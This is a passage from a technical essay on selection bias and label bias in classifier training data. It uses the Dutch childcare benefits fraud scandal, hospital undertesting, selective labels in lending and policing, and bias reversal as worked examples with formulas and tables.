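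The administration could treat a parent as a fraudster over a missing signature or a late payment and demand large sums back at once. It also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to seize funds whether or not an accusation was correct. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, some of whom lost their homes, and the scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

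The model used whether a person had Dutch citizenship as an input, and gave higher risk scores to people who didn't. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the data protection authority separately found the administration's processing of applicants' dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper".

The possible selection bias concerns the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a register of fraud signals that the administration used from November 2013 to February 2020. Two state secretaries confirmed in written answers to the lower house of parliament that the administration had used a copy of the register in 2013 to initially fill the benefits model (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, 2020). The authority later fined the administration €3.7 million over the register. The authority's chairman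 said that people "were often wrongly labeled as fraudsters", according to the Associated Press (AP) story *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens analysed the full database for *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). It found entries on at least 244,273 people, in four tables:

| Kind of entry | Entries | Share |
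|---|---|---|
| Signals of fraud in returns | 386,475 | 71% |
| Projects and other | 63,340 | 12% |
| Tips and reports | 46,734 | 9% |
| Information requests, mainly from public bodies | 45,735 | 8% |

These counts do little to support Favier and colleagues' claim that the register relied heavily on citizens' tips. Tips and reports make up 9% of the entries, and about 7,200 of those list the police, prosecutors or fiscal investigators as their source. Many other entries came from the administration's own selection rules, which flagged returns with irregular deductions.

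These counts are inconclusive, however. They cover the register in its final state, not the 2013 copy. Only 10% of the entries concerned benefits, and tips may have made up a different share of those than of the register as a whole. About 100,000 entries came from older systems and had no traceable origin.

The next step in the inference is that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same offence. The register had no field for nationality. Officials sometimes mentioned it in free-text notes, but the authority found such mentions in only 0.3% of tax entries and 1% of benefits entries. Matching the listed people to population records could show whether foreigners were over-represented, but not whether people reported them more readily. That would require knowing how many people in each group committed fraud, including those who were never caught.

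In one documented selective step, benefits staff registered only the outside signals they thought worth investigating, about 10% of those they received. Staff handling personal and small-business taxes registered, in principle, every signal. A parent's nationality could have influenced the benefits staff's judgement, but the 10% figure is not evidence that it did.

The authority did find faults that resemble label bias. In some cases the administration marked people as fraudsters without a proper investigation. When an inquiry found no fraud, officials often failed to record the result, so the suspicion remained.

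If Favier and colleagues are right about the tips, foreign offenders are over-reported, which raises s₀ for that group because the positive label here is an honest claim. Suppose that 2% of claimants in each group commit fraud, and that all claimants are equally likely to enter the data except foreign offenders, who are twice as likely. By the odds relation, the recorded odds of fraud among foreigners would double, and their apparent fraud rate would be 3.9%. A model trained on these data with citizenship as a feature would give foreigners higher risk scores, even though both groups commit fraud at the same rate.

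Amnesty International instead attributes the use of nationality to an assumption, by the people who designed or used the model, that people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. If they built that assumption into the scores, foreigners would have received higher scores even with representative training data.

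## One model for both biases

A dataset can have both biases at once. Qualified members of a group may apply elsewhere, and an assessor may mark down some of those who do apply. Unlike Favier and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues combined the two biases into a single error rate so that they could train classifiers with methods designed for label noise. Their arithmetic is correct, but a single rate doesn't distinguish missing people from mislabelled people, and that difference affects whom a classifier accepts.

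### The combined bias rate

In Zhang and colleagues' model, selection removes only members of the protected group with positive fair labels. Let r be the share of that group with a positive fair label in the population. Selection cuts this share to r/σ, where σ = 1 means nobody is missing and a larger σ means more positives are missing. The paper numbers the protected group 0 in its main text and 1 in its appendix, but the formulas describe the same group, so they don't need the index.

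The first step is to turn σ into a keep probability. Of N people in the group, rN are positive and (1 − r)N are negative. If each positive stays with probability s, then srN positives remain alongside all the negatives. Their share has to equal r/σ:

sr / (sr + 1 − r) = r / σ

Dividing both sides by r and cross-multiplying gives σs = sr + 1 − r, and therefore

s = (1 − r) / (σ − r)

This s is the keep probability s₁ from the model of selection bias, with s₀ = 1. The same σ means different amounts of selection in groups with different r. With σ = 1.1, a group loses 10% of its positives if r is 0.1, 17% if r is 0.5, and 50% if r is 0.9. The loss grows with r because removing positives barely changes their share when almost everyone is positive. In their experiments on selection, Zhang and colleagues raised σ from 1.01 to 1.1, which corresponds to losing between 2% and 17% of the positives in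 a group with r = 0.5.

The second step adds the label flips. A fair positive shows up as an observed positive only if the person stays in the data and also keeps the right label, which happens with probability s(1 − θ⁻). The combined bias rate ε is the share of fair positives for whom this fails:

ε = 1 − s(1 − θ⁻)

Zhang and colleagues write the same relation with θ⁻ on the left. Substituting for s gives 1 − θ⁻ = (1 − ε)(σ − r)/(1 − r), which rearranges to their formula:

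θ⁻ = ((σ − r)ε + 1 − σ) / (1 − r)

If σ = 1, nobody is missing and ε equals θ⁻. The other flip rate, θ⁺, doesn't appear because selection removes no negatives, so the number wrongly labeled positive stays the same.

Take 1,000 people with r = 0.5, σ = 1.1, θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0.05. The keep probability is 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, and ε is 1 − 0.833 × 0.75 = 0.375. On average, the people end up as follows:

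| Fair label | In the population | Missing from the data | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 500 | 83.3 | 312.5 | 104.2 |
| Negative | 500 | 0 | 25 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000 | 83.3 | 337.5 | 579.2 |

### Missing positives and flipped positives

Zhang and colleagues' ε covers both positives observed as negative and positives missing from the data, although they describe it as the proportion of the group's positives that are finally observed as negative. In the example, ε represents 187.5 people, of whom 104.2 are observed as negative and 83.3 are missing from the data.

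An analyst who takes the description literally would attribute the data to label noise alone, with a flip rate of 0.375. This model predicts 337.5 observed positives, which is correct, but 662.5 observed negatives, which is 83.3 too many. The predicted positive rate is therefore 33.8%, while the actual rate is 36.8%.

The discrepancy matters because a classifier that minimises errors weighs observed positives against observed negatives. A missing positive shifts that balance by one case, while a positive flipped to negative shifts it by two, because the positives lose a case and the negatives gain one. Adding missing and flipped people together in one rate gives them equal weight, which overstates the effect of selection.

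### Blum and Stangl's three parameters

Blum and Stangl had already published a joint model with separate parameters for the two biases. In the disadvantaged group, each example whose true label is positive stays in the data with probability β_POS, and each whose true label is negative stays with probability β_NEG. Each positive example that stays is then mislabeled as negative with probability ν. The other group's data are assumed to be unbiased.

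The two models are special cases of one with four rates:

| | s₁ | s₀ | θ⁻ | θ⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | (1 − r)/(σ − r) | 1 | any | any |
| Blum and Stangl | β_POS | β_NEG | ν | 0 |

Neither contains the other. Blum and Stangl let negatives go missing but never gain a positive label, and Zhang and colleagues do the reverse.

With separate parameters, the model can represent biases that shift the observed positive rate in opposite directions. Blum and Stangl give an example in which the features determine the true label and a quarter of the group is positive. No positives are missing, but half of them are labelled negative, and two thirds of the negatives are missing. Starting from 1,200 people, the data would contain 150 correctly labelled positives, 150 positives labelled negative, and 300 negatives. The observed positive rate would still be a quarter (150 out of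 600), so comparing positive rates would not reveal either bias. Yet rejecting the entire group would produce 150 errors on this data, the same number as using the true rule, so a learner that minimises errors could choose either.

### The cutoff under both biases

The general cutoff follows from counting people, as it did for each bias alone. The derivation assumes that:

- a person's chance of entering the data depends only on group and fair label;
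- among those who enter, the chance of a wrong label also depends only on group and fair label;
- the classifier can tell which group a person belongs to;
- the learner has enough data, and flexible enough rules, to match the observed chances.

The calculation stays within one group, so it doesn't need Zhang and colleagues' assumption that features are independent of group.

Take N people in the group with the same features and a true chance q. Selection leaves s₁Nq positives and s₀N(1 − q) negatives, and the flips then move some of each to the other side. Leaving out the common factor N:

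labelled positive: s₁(1 − θ⁻)q + s₀θ⁺(1 − q)

labelled negative: s₁θ⁻q + s₀(1 − θ⁺)(1 − q)

The observed chance is the first line divided by the sum of both. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, point out that several published bias models have this form, one linear function of the true chance divided by another. If s₁ and s₀ are equal, the denominator is constant and the observed chance is a linear function of the true chance, as under label bias. If both flip rates are zero, the formula multiplies the true odds by s₁/s₀, as under selection bias.

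An error-minimising classifier predicts a positive when the first line exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in q and 1 − q gives

s₁(1 − 2θ⁻)q > s₀(1 − 2θ⁺)(1 − q)

and, for flip rates below one half,

q / (1 − q) > (s₀ / s₁) × (1 − 2θ⁺) / (1 − 2θ⁻)

The required odds are therefore the product of the requirements for each bias alone. Sharma and Deshpande derived the case θ⁺ = 0 for classifiers trained to satisfy equal opportunity. Their result includes an extra term for the effect of that constraint, and it reduces to (s₀/s₁)/(1 − 2θ⁻) when the constraint has no effect.

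Suppose that half of a group's positives are missing and the assessor labels a quarter of the rest negative, so that s₁ = 0.5, s₀ = 1, θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0. Each bias alone doubles the required odds to 2 to 1, a true chance of 2/3, and together they raise the odds to 4 to 1, a true chance of 0.8. Among 1,000 people with a true chance of 0.8, for example, selection leaves 400 of the 800 positives and all 200 negatives. The assessor then labels 300 of the 400 positives correctly and the other 100 as negative, which gives 300 people with each label.

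Because the effects multiply, two biases that a group could survive separately can together lead a classifier to reject all of it. In Blum and Stangl's setting, where the best rule is wrong about each person with probability η, people on the accepted side have true odds of (1 − η)/η. The learner rejects the whole group when

(1 − η)s₁(1 − 2θ⁻) < ηs₀

The same expression appears in the conditions of Blum and Stangl's theorem on when an equal-opportunity constraint recovers the best rule. With η = 0.1, the accepted people have odds of 9 to 1. A flip rate of 0.4 requires odds of 5 to 1, and losing half the positives requires 2 to 1, so they pass under either bias alone. The two biases together require 10 to 1, so none of them pass.

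Selection does not shift the cutoff if it removes positives and negatives at the same rate, because s₀/s₁ is then 1. This may help explain a result in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which varied under-representation and label bias on several datasets. Label bias affected fairness considerably more, mainly by changing the disadvantaged group's true positive rate. The formula would predict this difference if the under-sampling did not depend on the outcome. Even with a weak label bias, 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely was better than including it. That is plausible where one rule works well for both groups, since the other group's records are then enough to learn it.

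### The cost of treating the combined rate as a flip rate

The cutoff formula makes it possible to measure the error that comes from reading ε as a flip rate. Return to the group of 1,000 and set θ⁺ to zero for simplicity. Several combinations of selection and mislabelling give ε = 0.375:

| Process | s₁ | θ⁻ | Observed positives | Observed negatives | True chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
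| Flips only | 1 | 0.375 | 312.5 | 687.5 | 0.80 |
| Both biases | 0.833 | 0.25 | 312.5 | 604.2 | 0.71 |
| Selection only | 0.625 | 0 | 312.5 | 500 | 0.62 |

All three leave the same number of observed positives, and ε determines only that number in this case. With both biases, the required odds are 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, or a true chance of 0.71. An analyst who put ε into the label-noise formula would get required odds of 4, or a true chance of 0.8, and overestimate how harsh the classifier is.

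A correction based on that figure would go too far. To accept everyone in the group with a true chance above 0.5, the analyst should lower the group's cutoff on the observed chance from 0.5 to 0.34. The label-noise formula with ε gives a cutoff of 0.31, which would admit people with a true chance above about 0.46. Correcting only for the real flip rate of 0.25 would not go far enough. The cutoff would be 0.375, which still requires a true chance of 0.55, because this correction fixes the labels but doesn't account for the people missing from the data.

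The discrepancy grows with the bias. If s₁ is 0.5 and θ⁻ is 0.2, then ε is 0.6. The label-noise formula then implies that a classifier would reject even people who are certain to be qualified, but the actual cutoff is a 0.77 true chance of being qualified.

### Selection on the recorded label

Blum and Stangl assume that a person's chance of being missing from the data depends on their true label, even if the recorded label is wrong. This is reasonable when qualified people decide not to apply. In other cases, selection happens after labelling and depends on the recorded label. For example, an employer might keep every rejected application on file but lose half the files of the people it accepted.

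Let k₁ and k₀ be the probabilities that an observed positive and an observed negative stay in the data. With θ⁺ = 0, the same counting gives

q / (1 − q) > k₀ / (k₁(1 − θ⁻) − k₀θ⁻)

provided that the denominator is positive. With k₁ = 0.5, k₀ = 1 and θ⁻ = 0.25, the required odds are 1/(0.375 − 0.25) = 8, or a true chance of 0.89. The same three numbers gave 0.8 when selection depended on the fair label.

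To see where the difference comes from, take 900 people with the same features, of whom 800 are qualified:

| Selection depends on | Qualified, labelled positive | Qualified, labelled negative | Unqualified, labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair label | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded label | 300 | 200 | 100 |

When selection depends on the fair label, it removes half of the qualified people before the assessor sees them, which also halves the number of wrong labels. Selection that depends on the recorded label keeps everyone wrongly labeled negative, so all 200 wrong labels remain and count against everyone with the same features. The collapse also comes sooner. With θ⁻ = 0.25, the classifier rejects even people who are certain to be qualified once fewer than a third of the observed positives remain. Selection on the fair label never has that effect as long as some positives remain and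 θ⁻ is below one half.

In both rows of the table, 300 of the 800 qualified people appear as observed positives. Both rows therefore have an ε of 0.625, so ε cannot be used to distinguish the two processes.

The order of the two steps doesn't matter in itself. If the flips come first but selection still depends on the fair label, the answer is again 0.8. An analyst can also restate selection on recorded labels in terms of fair labels. In the second row, 500 of the 800 qualified people remain and 200 of those have the wrong label, so s₁ = 0.625 and θ⁻ = 0.4. The general formula then gives 1.6 × 5 = 8, as before. The four-rate model therefore covers both cases, as long as the rates describe what happened to people with each fair label. An analyst who knows only what share of recorded positives went missing cannot use that share as s₁.

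### Each observed label as a mixture

Label noise is too narrow a model for the two biases together, but research on noisy labels also has a broader one. In the mutual contamination model, each observed class is a mixture of the two true classes. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, define it with two distributions. Within one group, let P₁ be the distribution of features among fair positives, and P₀ the distribution among fair negatives. The observed classes then have the distributions

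observed positives: (1 − κ₁)P₁ + κ₁P₀

observed negatives: κ₀P₁ + (1 − κ₀)P₀

Here κ₁ is the share of observed positives whose fair label is negative, and κ₀ is the share of observed negatives whose fair label is positive. The two shares must add up to less than one. The observed base rate is a separate quantity, and Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that it need not be related to the true base rate.

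Selection followed by flipping fits this description. Every fair positive in the group has the same chance of staying and the same chance of getting a wrong label, so the fair positives in each observed class are a random sample of all the group's fair positives, and their features follow P₁. By the same reasoning, the features of the fair negatives in each observed class follow P₀. Each observed class is therefore a mixture of P₁ and P₀ in proportions that come from the counts. In the example with θ⁺ = 0.05, 25 of the 337.5 observed positives are fair negatives, so κ₁ is 7.4%. Of the 579.2 observed negatives, 104.2 are fair positives, so κ₀ is 18%.

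The model suits problems where nobody has pure examples of either class. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, which matters for monitoring nuclear materials. Fission produces both, and background neutrons reach the detector even when it is recording a strong gamma-ray source. So each sample is a mixture, and the relative sizes of the samples need not reflect how common each particle is.

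Ordinary label noise is a special case with an extra restriction. If labels flip and nobody leaves, the data still contain all the fair positives, so the contamination shares and the true base rate together fix the observed base rate. Call the true base rate π and the observed one π′. Then

π = (1 − κ₁)π′ + κ₀(1 − π′)

In the example, π is 50% and the right-hand side is 45.5%, the share of fair positives after selection. Label noise with the same contamination shares and true base rate would have produced an observed positive rate of 42.9%, but the actual rate is 36.8%. No pair of flip rates applied to the original population can reproduce these data.

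In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) likewise call label noise a "strict special case" of mutual contamination. They add that label noise leaves the overall distribution of features unchanged, whereas contamination generally changes it. Methods built for mutual contamination therefore also work on noisy labels, but methods built for noisy labels may fail when people are also missing from the data.

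Blum and Stangl's joint model produces a one-sided version, because no true negative ever receives a positive label. Every observed positive is therefore a true positive, and κ₁ is zero. The observed negatives include both true negatives and mislabelled positives. This resembles learning from positive and unlabelled data, in which a researcher has one group of confirmed positives and a second group of people who could be either, such as a lender's confirmed good payers and everyone else. Blanchard and colleagues treat one-sided noise and positive-unlabelled learning as the same problem.

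*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) also applied mutual contamination to fairness, but used it to model errors in recorded group membership, as when survey respondents conceal their group. That model mixes the groups with each other, whereas label and selection bias mix the positives and negatives within each group.

### Why the ranking within a group survives

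The two biases together preserve the ranking of people within a group, as each does alone. Write o for a person's true odds, q/(1 − q). Dividing the count of observed positives by the count of observed negatives gives

observed odds = (s₁(1 − θ⁻)o + s₀θ⁺) / (s₁θ⁻o + s₀(1 − θ⁺))

This ratio rises with o when the product of the outer coefficients, s₁(1 − θ⁻) × s₀(1 − θ⁺), exceeds the product of the inner ones, s₀θ⁺ × s₁θ⁻. The difference between the two products simplifies to

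s₁s₀(1 − θ⁻ − θ⁺)

If θ⁻ + θ⁺ is below one and some positives and some negatives stay in the data, the ranking stays the same. If the flip rates add up to one, a label carries no information about who deserves it, and everyone has the same observed odds of a positive label. If they add up to more than one, the ranking reverses.

Menon and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any mutual contamination model, and Sharma and Deshpande prove it for the bias models they consider. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that every cutoff on the true scale selects the same people as some cutoff on the observed scale. A classifier trained on the biased data can thus identify the strongest members of a group as well as one trained on fair data, and its errors come from where the cutoff falls.

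Those errors can be large when the biases differ between groups. In their experiments on selection, Zhang and colleagues gave the protected group the flip rates used in the example, θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0.05, and gave the other group the reverse, θ⁻ = 0.05 and θ⁺ = 0.25. For groups with r = 0.5 and σ = 1.1, the observed chances would be:

| True chance | Observed chance, protected group | Observed chance, other group |
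|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Both columns rise steadily, so the ranking within each group is correct. But a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 on the observed chance would accept people from the other group if their true chance of being qualified is above 0.36, and people from the protected group only if it is above 0.68. In a combined ranking, a protected applicant who is certain to be qualified would rank about the same as an applicant from the other group whose true chance is 0.71.

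### A cutoff that the biases do not move

Correcting a cutoff generally requires knowing the four rates, but the cutoff at a group's fair base rate can be corrected without them. A person whose true chance equals that rate has the same mix of possible outcomes as the group as a whole. The biases change both mixes in the same way, so the person's observed chance equals the group's observed base rate. The biases also preserve the order of people's chances, so a person's observed chance exceeds the observed base rate exactly when their true chance exceeds the fair base rate.

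This explains when a hidden bias does harm. In the earlier example of a dataset with no gap, where s₀ = 0.5 and θ⁻ = 0.25, the positive rate stayed at 50%. That is also the classifier's usual cutoff, so the cutoff stayed in the right place. The general formula gives the same result, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. In Blum and Stangl's example, the positive rate stayed at 25%. A cutoff of 25% would still have worked, but the usual cutoff of 50% had moved so far that nobody could exceed it. An unchanged positive rate therefore guarantees unchanged decisions only if the group's base rate equals the cutoff in use.

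Menon and colleagues use this fixed point to show that one measure of performance is immune to contamination. The balanced error is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of positives that a classifier rejects). The classifier that minimises it accepts everyone whose chance exceeds the base rate. The observed and true versions are related by

observed balanced error = (1 − κ₁ − κ₀) × true balanced error + (κ₁ + κ₀)/2

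In the 1,000-person example, a classifier with a true balanced error of 20% would have an observed balanced error of 27.6%. The observed value is too high, but the classifier with the lowest observed value also has the lowest true value. Menon and colleagues proved that, if the contamination can take any form, balanced error is essentially the only measure that an analyst can optimise in this way without knowing the contamination shares or the true base rate.

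If two groups have equal base rates, using each group's observed positive rate as its cutoff therefore applies the same standard to both, whatever the four rates are. That standard may still be a poor one. If only 10% of each group is qualified, it accepts everyone whose true chance of being qualified is above 10%, which most employers would consider far too lenient. Lu and colleagues object to balanced error on similar grounds, arguing that ordinary error is the more natural measure for classification and that optimising balanced error can mislead unless positives and negatives are about equally common.

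These results concern the observed chances, which a real training program only approximates by minimising a loss, a penalty that depends on both whether each prediction is right and how confident it is. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) showed that training for the best balanced error or the best ranking may produce a different classifier when the labels are contaminated. This cannot happen with a symmetric loss, for which the penalties for the same prediction under a positive label and under a negative label always add up to the same total. In the paper's experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better on contaminated data than many standard ones. However, the observed chances cannot be recovered from the resulting scores, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to correct the cutoffs afterwards. They can be recovered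 with the widely used logistic loss, if the model is flexible enough to fit them.

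## When selection and labelling depend on each other

The four-rate model treats selection and labelling as separate steps, each with fixed rates. In practice, a single decision often determines both. If a doctor orders no test, nobody learns whether the patient was ill, and if a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bias depends on how the people who build the dataset handle these missing outcomes, and on what the doctor or the bank knew when making the decision.

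### Missing outcomes recorded as negative

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, one of them a protected group, with 200 ill people in each and a test that is always right. Doctors test 60% of the protected group and 90% of the other, regardless of who is ill. The hospital wants a model that directs care to the sick, so the positive label is illness.

| | Other group | Protected group |
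|---|---|---|
| Ill, tested | 180 | 120 |
| Ill, untested | 20 | 80 |
| Healthy, tested | 720 | 480 |
| Healthy, untested | 80 | 320 |
| Illness rate if the untested count as healthy | 18% | 12% |
| Illness rate if the analyst drops the untested | 20% | 20% |

Even if doctors test the same patients, the effect on the classifier depends on how the analyst handles those who weren't tested. If the analyst records them as healthy, the ill people among them get wrong labels, and θ⁻ is 40% in the protected group and 10% in the other. By the cutoff formula, an error-minimising classifier then flags patients in the protected group only if their true chance of illness is above 0.83, compared with 0.56 in the other group. If the analyst drops untested patients instead, s₁ and s₀ are both 0.6 in the protected group and both 0.9 in the other. Because s₁ and s₀ are equal within each group, the odds of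 illness don't change, and the only loss is a smaller sample.

Dropping the untested is not always the safer choice, because doctors usually do pay attention to who seems ill. Let t₁ be the share of ill people they test and t₀ the share of healthy people. Recording the untested as healthy gives θ⁻ = 1 − t₁, whatever t₀ is. Dropping them gives s₁ = t₁ and s₀ = t₀. The odds that a patient needs are then

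untested recorded as healthy: 1 / (2t₁ − 1), for t₁ above one half

untested dropped: t₀ / t₁

If doctors still test 60% of the protected group, but test 90% of its ill members and 52.5% of its healthy ones, recording the untested people as healthy gives an illness rate of 18%, close to the true 20%. Dropping the untested people instead leaves 180 ill people out of 600 tested, or 30%, and the cutoff falls to a true chance of illness of 0.37.

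Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, coined the term "disparate censorship" for a difference in testing rates between groups. They call it "undertesting" when the difference is among patients at the same risk. One of their examples is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Many definitions of sepsis rely on laboratory results, so an untested patient is negative by definition. Developers also justify labelling untested patients as negative by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients may not work for untested ones.

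In records from a Boston hospital, Chang and colleagues found that black patients were less likely than white patients to receive several common tests, including blood cultures, which help to diagnose sepsis. These raw rates could reflect differences in age or illness. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared emergency visits by black and white patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and urgency score. At the Boston hospital, matching cut the gap in testing rates for blood counts from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The remaining gap for blood cultures was 0.9 points. But black patients were about two points more likely to get a troponin test, which checks for heart damage. A hospital in Michigan showed a similar pattern. These gaps are far smaller than the 30 points in the example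 above, but they don't reveal the flip rates, which depend on how many ill patients went untested.

Undertesting does not always make a model worse for one group than for the other. The 2022 paper measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). If both groups have the same features and the same risk at those features, a model that doesn't use group membership ranks both equally well or equally badly. If one group is at higher risk, undertesting that group creates a gap in AUC, because that group supplies most of the positive cases. In the simulations, undertesting the lower-risk group left the gap at or below 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. These results assume that the features determine illness exactly and that doctors mostly test patients above some level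 of risk. They also concern only ranking within and between groups, so a model could do well on this measure and still use a badly placed cutoff.

In a later paper, Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the observed label as the product of two quantities:

observed label = true label × tested

where "tested" is 1 or 0. If the recorded features capture everything that affects both testing and illness, a model trained only on tested patients will estimate the true chance correctly, given enough data. The weakness is that doctors may test almost nobody of a certain kind, which leaves the model to guess about them. Their method, DCEM, starts with a model trained on the tested, uses it to fill in a probability of illness for everyone else, and retrains on the result. While retraining, it lowers the estimates for untested patients of the kind that doctors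 usually test.

They compared the options in a simulation where doctors tested a quarter of the people and undertested the higher-risk group, repeating it with different relations between features and illness:

| Training method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Untested recorded as healthy | 0.657 |
| Tested people only | 0.815 |
| DCEM | 0.787 |

Training only on tested people gave the best median result, but its worst result was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for DCEM. Chang and Wiens then used data from 5,301 real hospital patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis, and hid some of the results to imitate biased testing. In the setting they highlight, DCEM reached a median AUC of 0.620, which was better than training only on tested patients and close to the 0.633 for a model trained with all the labels.

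### Outcomes seen only after a positive decision

A bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and a university sees grades only for the students it admits. This is the selective labels problem. Let π(x, a) be the chance that the decision-maker accepts a person from group a with features x. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, give the distribution of the labelled cases, which in the notation used here is

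P_data(x, a, y) ∝ P(y | x, a) × π(x, a) × P(x, a)

Because the acceptance rule selects on features alone, it changes the mix of people in the data but not the chance of each label at given features. But if π is zero for some kind of applicant, the data contain no labels for them. Rateike and colleagues therefore use decision rules that give everyone some chance of acceptance. They also allow for the revealed label being wrong. In their running example, a university wants students with high potential but sees only grades, which may understate the potential of one group. The formula then describes a selected sample of biased labels. To learn about potential without observing it, they assume equal base rates.

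### How a stricter bar can make a group look better

The formula requires π to depend only on recorded features and group, but loan officers and managers usually know more than the file contains. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that in this case discrimination can push a model's predictions in favour of the group that suffered it, an effect they call "bias reversal".

Suppose a protected group and another group each have 300 loan applicants, all with identical files. In unrecorded interviews, the loan officer learns that in each group, 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 70% chance and 100 have a 50% chance. The officer requires at least an 80% chance from protected applicants but only 60% from the others. The protected group gets 100 loans and repays 90, while the other group gets 200 and repays 160. A model trained on the file and the group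 will predict a 90% chance of repayment for protected applicants and 80% for the others, although the true average is 70% in both groups.

The result depends on what the analyst asks the model to predict:

| Label and training cases | Protected group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among people who got loans | 90% | 80% |
| Repayment, with rejected applicants recorded as defaulting | 30% | 53% |
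| The officer's decision, among all applicants | 33% | 67% |

Rambachan and Roth prove that the first kind of model becomes more favourable to a group as the decision-maker's bias against it grows, while the other two become less favourable. Their main example is police searches for contraband. Officers who search black pedestrians on weaker suspicion find contraband on a smaller share of those they search, so a model trained on those searches gives black pedestrians lower risk scores. They illustrate this with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013. They treat the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information and remove some searches to simulate different degrees of bias. As the simulated police became more biased, fewer black pedestrians fell in the top half of predicted risk when the label was whether a search found contraband, and more did when the label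 was the search itself.

Reversal requires the decision-maker to discriminate by applying a different bar, and to have informative knowledge that the data lack. If the officer had relied on the file alone, acceptance would have revealed nothing extra about the applicant. Under fairly mild conditions, random errors in the officer's judgement don't overturn the result, but Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, might. The applicant's group must also be among the model's inputs or be possible to infer from them. Otherwise, the stricter bar also affects predictions for people in the other group with similar files, and the difference between the groups' average predictions can move in either direction.

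Finally, the recorded outcome must be correct. This is doubtful in hiring, where the manager who sets the stricter standard may also rate the people who meet it. With the numbers above, if the manager wrongly marked down more than about 11% of the protected group's good performers, the group's recorded success rate would fall from 90% to below 80%, and the model would favour the other group.

When reversal occurs, it makes predictions more favourable but not more accurate. The predicted 90% is further from the truth than the 80% that an unbiased officer's loans would have produced. The theorem compares a group's treatment under different degrees of bias, so it does not imply that the model will favour that group over the other when their true chances differ.

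Unrecorded knowledge can also destroy the ranking within a group. Any combination of fixed rates preserves that ranking, as long as the flip rates add up to less than one. Suppose a model sees only heart traces. Of 1,000 patients with abnormal traces, 200 are ill, and doctors test 90% of both the ill and the healthy. Of 1,000 patients with normal traces, 100 are ill, and doctors test only those with alarming symptoms: 90 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. Among tested patients, 20% of those with abnormal traces are ill, compared with 50% of those with normal traces. A model trained on the tested patients will therefore rate normal traces as more dangerous. No single correction for the group will fix the ranking, because the ratio s₁/s₀ is 1 for abnormal traces and 9 for normal ones.

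Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in real data. They trained three models on heart traces from patients who had undergone an invasive heart examination, to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among these patients. Among patients who had not had the examination, their AUCs for serious heart events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing. The difference in outcomes could account for some of the drop, but models trained on types of heart attack that usually show up in the trace kept AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for the same events in the same unexamined patients. The study did not compare social groups, but the mechanism would affect them differently if doctors relied on unrecorded signs more for one group than for another.

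### Decisions that choose the next training cases

A model trained on past decisions often guides the next ones, which produce its next training data. This feedback corrects some errors and preserves others. If a bank overestimates a group's chance of repaying, it will lend to its members, see the defaults and lower its estimate. If it underestimates the group, it will refuse them and never see whether they would have repaid. If it also records refused applicants as defaulters, each refusal makes the next more likely. Chang and colleagues describe the same loop in hospitals, where undertesting lowers a group's risk scores and low scores lead to less testing.

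Selective labels also make the unfairness hard to measure. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that equal opportunity always appears to hold among accepted people, because the true positive rate in a sample of accepted people is 100% for every group. A common remedy is to fill in the missing labels with a model's guesses. They prove that the measured gap between the groups' shares of qualified people is then

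measured gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

where r is a group's rejection rate, ε is the average error of the guesses for its rejected members (guess minus truth), and the subscript 1 marks the protected group. Recording every missing outcome as negative is the crudest guess of this kind. In the testing example, the untested shares are 0.4 and 0.1 and the guess is 0.2 too low in both groups, which gives −0.08 + 0.02, or −6 percentage points. That is the gap between 12% and 18%. A system trained to shrink the measured gap could do so by changing whom it rejects while the true gap stayed the same.

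### Arrest records

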